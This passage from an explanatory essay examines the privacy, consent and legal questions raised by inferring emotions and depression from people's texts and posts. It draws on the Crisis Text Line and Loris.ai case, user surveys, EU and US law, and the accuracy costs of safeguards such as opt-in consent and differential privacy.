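Samaritans Radar used public posts to single out identifiable people, whereas the dispute over Crisis Text Line concerned private messages from which the charity had removed names and other identifying details. Crisis Text Line, an American charity, has answered people in distress by text message since 2013. On 28 January 2022 Politico reported that the charity had been giving conversation data to Loris.ai, a company it partly owned. According to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*, Loris used the data to develop software that helps customer-service agents judge a customer's mood in a chat. Loris had advertised that its AI drew on nearly 200 million messages.

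Crisis Text Line's *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022) announced on 31 January that the charity had stopped sharing data with Loris and had asked Loris to delete the data. It also said that Loris had not accessed any of the data since the beginning of 2020.

boyd (2022), in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, gives an insider's account. danah boyd, a technology researcher who writes the name in lower case, was a founding member of the charity's board. The board let the charity's founder set up Loris and kept a significant share in it, and some directors hoped that dividends would one day pay for the helpline. boyd voted in favour for another reason, which was that teaching more people to handle hard conversations might reduce the need for a helpline. boyd now regrets the vote, and had always known that nobody in crisis reads the terms of service.

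Privacy advocates objected to commercial use itself. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2022) noted that the charity's website had ruled it out in 2016 with the words "Never ever ever". EPIC had praised the charity as a model steward of data in 2018, after a discussion that covered only academic research. It protested when the charity quoted that praise in its defence.

The charity's chief executive, Trujillo (2025), has since written in *Response From Crisis Text Line* that it never made money from personally identifiable information and did not gain financially from Loris. Trujillo discloses having previously worked for an investor in Loris. Even if both claims about money are right, they don't answer EPIC's objection. None of these accounts reports that anyone was identified, but people who wrote in a crisis had not knowingly offered their conversations to improve customer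 service.

Crisis Text Line has put a plain summary at the top of its terms, but under its *Privacy Policy*, starting a conversation counts as agreeing, and anyone who disagrees may not use the service. The practical choice comes afterwards, when people who know about the option can text DELETE to have the conversation removed.

### What users think of emotion inference

People tend to like the idea of detecting depression from social media posts more than having it done to them. In *Public Opinions on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression*, Ford, Curlewis and colleagues (2019) surveyed 183 UK social media users in 2018 about software that would detect depression from Facebook posts in order to advertise mental health services, on the assumption that it worked well.

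| Answer | Share who said yes |
|---|---|
| Supports using such software | 60.0% (96 of 160) |
| Would consent to analysis of their own posts | 43.9% (69 of 157) |
| Would be comfortable with it without explicit consent | 15.3% (24 of 157) |

Ford and colleagues advertised the survey through mental health charities, and 62% of respondents had at some time had depressive symptoms bad enough to consider seeking help. The results therefore represent the people such software is meant to find fairly well, but the general public poorly. On average, respondents slightly disagreed that the benefit to society outweighed the risk to their privacy (2.73 on a scale where 3 is neutral). They were less comfortable with a person reading their posts for signs of depression than with a program doing so, which is a problem for companies that present human review as a safeguard.

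People view mental health monitoring more favourably when it singles nobody out. In *Ethical issues in using Twitter for population-level depression monitoring*, Mikal, Hurst and Conway (2016) held five focus groups with 26 American Twitter users, 16 of whom reported a diagnosis of depression. Most were fairly positive about monitoring population mental health, provided that researchers reported only aggregates. Many said that posting in public implied consent. But some of the same users believed that old tweets were hard to retrieve or that hardly anyone would see them, so their consent rested partly on a mistake. The participants were also young, averaging 27, and recruitment worked best on Reddit.

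Asking for consent does not remove people's unease about emotion inference. In Roemmich and Andalibi's *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, a representative sample of 300 American adults and another 385 from minority groups or with mental illness judged 56 uses of it. Their judgments were generally unfavourable, even though every scenario assumed consent and confidentiality. The second group worried more about privacy but was also more positive about uses that could improve their access to care; they probably have more to gain and more to lose. A survey of nearly 600 Americans, described in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Feeling unheard* (2025), found low comfort with emotion inference in all 11 settings it covered, with health care the least unpopular. Both studies also covered inference from faces, so their results may not apply fully to text.

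More accurate inferences may not make people much more comfortable. Social media users interviewed by Grill and Andalibi (2022) for *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy* were uncomfortable even with correct inferences.

### European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, forbids organisations from processing data about an identifiable person's health unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice has largely settled that an inferred condition counts as health data. In August 2022, in a Lithuanian case about publishing the names of officials' partners, it held that data from which someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation get the same protection as a direct statement of it. In July 2023, in a case about Meta, it ruled that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed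 information is correct. In October 2024 it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though a customer might be buying for someone else.

A stored depression score for a named account is almost certainly health data, even if the score is wrong. A sadness score for a single tweet is harder to classify, because sadness isn't an illness. The purpose of the scoring probably matters, as it did to the ICO when it considered Samaritans Radar under the older British law.

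One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, and Samaritans relied on an earlier version of it. The court reads this exception narrowly. In another case against Meta, in October 2024, it held that a man who had spoken publicly about his sexual orientation had not allowed the company to process other data about his orientation. By that reasoning, someone who tweets about night shifts has not made a diagnosis public. Another exception, for protecting someone's life, applies only if the person is unable to consent, so it is a weak basis for screening millions of people who can. Facebook left out the EU when it expanded its suicide-detection tool in 2017.

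The GDPR gives researchers more freedom by letting EU or national law permit the use of health data for research, with safeguards. The GDPR doesn't apply to truly anonymous data, such as a county average from which nobody can work out an individual's score. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the definition of personal data, so what counts as anonymous may change.

The EU's AI Act adds little protection against inferring emotion from writing. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. But the act defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, meaning data about the body or physical behaviour. The ban doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission applied that limit to it in its guidelines of February 2025. Under the guidelines, the ban covers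 software that infers emotions from how someone types, but not from the content of the text. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which could interpret the ban more broadly. Unless they do, the GDPR would be the main legal obstacle for a European school that wanted to scan pupils' essays for sadness.

### American law

The main American health privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors, hospitals, insurers and their contractors. It would protect a score that a hospital calculated from a patient's Facebook posts and put in her record, but not the same score calculated by a social network for its own use. Roemmich and Andalibi warned in *Data Subjects' Conceptualizations of and Attitudes Toward Automatic Emotion Recognition-Enabled Wellbeing Interventions* (2021) that companies could therefore sell such inferences to insurers and advertisers, often without the person's knowledge.

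Some US states now regulate personal information that companies infer from other data. Washington's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024, requires companies to get consent before collecting health data beyond what a requested service needs. It explicitly covers health information that a company infers from other data with an algorithm, and it lets residents sue. Nevada has a similar law without the right to sue. California treats inferences that a business uses to profile someone as personal information. In 2022 its attorney general concluded that people can ask to see these inferences, even if the business drew them from public sources.

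The Washington law excludes information that people have lawfully made available to the general public, so a company could argue that it may score public tweets freely. It is unsettled whether an inference from public tweets is itself public. The law also excludes government agencies and their contractors, so it seems not to cover the monitoring of pupils in Vancouver, Washington.

To receive certain federal internet subsidies, schools must have a policy of monitoring what minors do online, though the law does not require them to score pupils' emotions. Federal law also lets schools share pupils' records with a contractor without parents' consent if the contractor does a job that staff would otherwise do.

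Some newer state laws on AI restrict the detection of emotions or mental states, but companies can hardly obey others without drawing such inferences from private messages. Illinois has barred licensed therapists since August 2025 from letting AI detect their clients' emotions or mental states, a rule that covers text but applies only in therapy. Since November 2025, New York has required companies that offer AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts in what users write. California has required companion chatbots since January 2026 to refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services.

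Enforcement has mostly targeted companies that broke their privacy promises. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made the online therapy company BetterHelp pay $7.8 million for sharing users' data with advertisers such as Facebook after promising to keep it private. The FTC would find it harder to act against a company that discloses its practices in terms that few users read. It also has little authority over non-profits, so it probably could not have acted on Crisis Text Line's dealings with Loris.

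### What safeguards cost in accuracy

Asking people to opt in lowers recall. If 44% of depressed users agreed, as in the British survey, a classifier that detects 60% of the depressed people it scores would find only 26% of all depressed users. If 26% agreed, as among the emergency patients in the Facebook study, it would find 16%. The people who agree may also differ from those who refuse, so a classifier trained on them could work less well for everyone else. But researchers can give people who opt in a questionnaire, which produces better labels than guessing from public posts. Someone willing to share years of posts would probably also answer nine questions, so opt-in scoring is mainly useful for noticing changes between questionnaires.

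*Emotion Recognition under Consideration of the Emotion Component Process Model* proposes that systems report only on groups, never on individuals. This rules out helping any particular person. A minimum group size, like the one Mangalik and colleagues set for counties, also excludes small places and doesn't fully protect individuals. If 200 people have an average score of 1.5000 and the average falls to 1.4925 when one of them closes her account, anyone can work out that she scored about 3.

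Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise, so that nobody can tell from a published figure whether one person's data went into it. For the average of n people on a scale from 0 to 5, the standard method adds noise with a typical size of

√2 × 5 ÷ (n × ε)

where ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect more. With ε at 1, the noise is 0.035 points for 200 people and 0.14 for 50. If people's scores typically vary by one point, chance already shifts the average of 200 people by about 0.07 and that of 50 people by 0.14, so one publication costs little accuracy for the larger group.

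Publishing scores weekly requires much more noise, because each release reveals a little more about the same people. Dividing the same protection equally over 52 weeks makes the noise 52 times as large, or 1.8 points for 200 people, which would hide any real change. More refined methods need less noise. Weighting increases the noise needed, because a pensioner counted ten times can move the average ten times as far.

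A phone can also score messages itself and send nothing unless it finds something serious. This keeps ordinary messages away from the company, but phones can run only small models, and compressing a model and running it on different software can change its decisions, as it did in Lin's tests. The company also can't count the cases its software missed, because it never sees the unflagged messages. Federated learning, in which devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central server, has the same drawback. Neither method makes the inference less intrusive for a pupil whose phone alerts the principal.

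Deleting the texts after scoring them limits what can leak, but it prevents anyone from checking a disputed flag or testing a better classifier on the same data. It also leaves the score, which may be the more sensitive record. And deleting data doesn't undo what a model has learned from them. In its statements, Crisis Text Line mentioned the data Loris had received but not the models Loris built with them. The FTC has sometimes ordered companies to destroy algorithms as well as data. In 2022 it ordered WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms developed with data it had improperly collected from children.

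Researchers who quote a post word for word may identify its writer, because anyone can type the sentence into a search engine. Paraphrasing only the published examples prevents this without affecting the classifier, but it makes the researchers' claims about language harder to check. If "I cant get up again lol" becomes "The writer is struggling to get out of bed", the paraphrase loses the "I" and the "lol", which are the kinds of words these studies count. A dataset paraphrased throughout before sharing would be of little use for testing whether depressed people say "I" more often.

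### Missed cases and silence

One argument for monitoring is that many people go without help. Ford and colleagues cite research in which British family doctors recorded fewer than half of likely depression cases, and a survey in which only 37% of adults with depression were getting treatment. Two-thirds of respondents to Crisis Text Line's optional post-conversation survey say they have no access to professional support. Chen and colleagues argue that social media lets researchers hear from people who hesitate to seek care. But Ford and colleagues also report that more than half of patients wait over three months to start therapy, so finding more cases would help only if someone could treat them.

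Inferring emotion from writing is easiest to defend when the writer has asked for help. When Crisis Text Line has too few counsellors, software analyses the first messages and moves people at greatest physical risk to the front of the queue. These texters want a reply, and their scores go only to the service they contacted. boyd concluded that the charity had a duty to keep improving this system with earlier texters' data, even without their direct consent, because a quick reply can save a life. boyd also admits that the signals can be biased, so some people may wait behind others who are in less danger.

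Monitoring people who haven't asked for help may stop them from writing about their distress. The evidence is mostly what people say they would do, as in the protests against Samaritans Radar, and a few accounts from pupils. Many people post less when distressed even without monitoring. Of the 44 respondents who told Ford and colleagues how much they post when very low, 33 said less than usual.

An invented example shows how many pupils would have to stop writing about their distress before monitoring lost its advantage in detection. Suppose that 40 pupils in a district write about serious distress in a year and that friends or teachers notice 10 of them. Monitoring software flags 24, and friends or teachers notice a quarter of the other 16, for a total of 28. The software would have to stop about 64% of the 40 pupils from writing before fewer of them were noticed than without it. On these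 figures, a moderate chilling effect would not outweigh the gain in detection, but no published study appears to have measured how many pupils actually stop writing. The calculation also leaves out pupils flagged by mistake and those who stop writing to the friends who used to comfort them.
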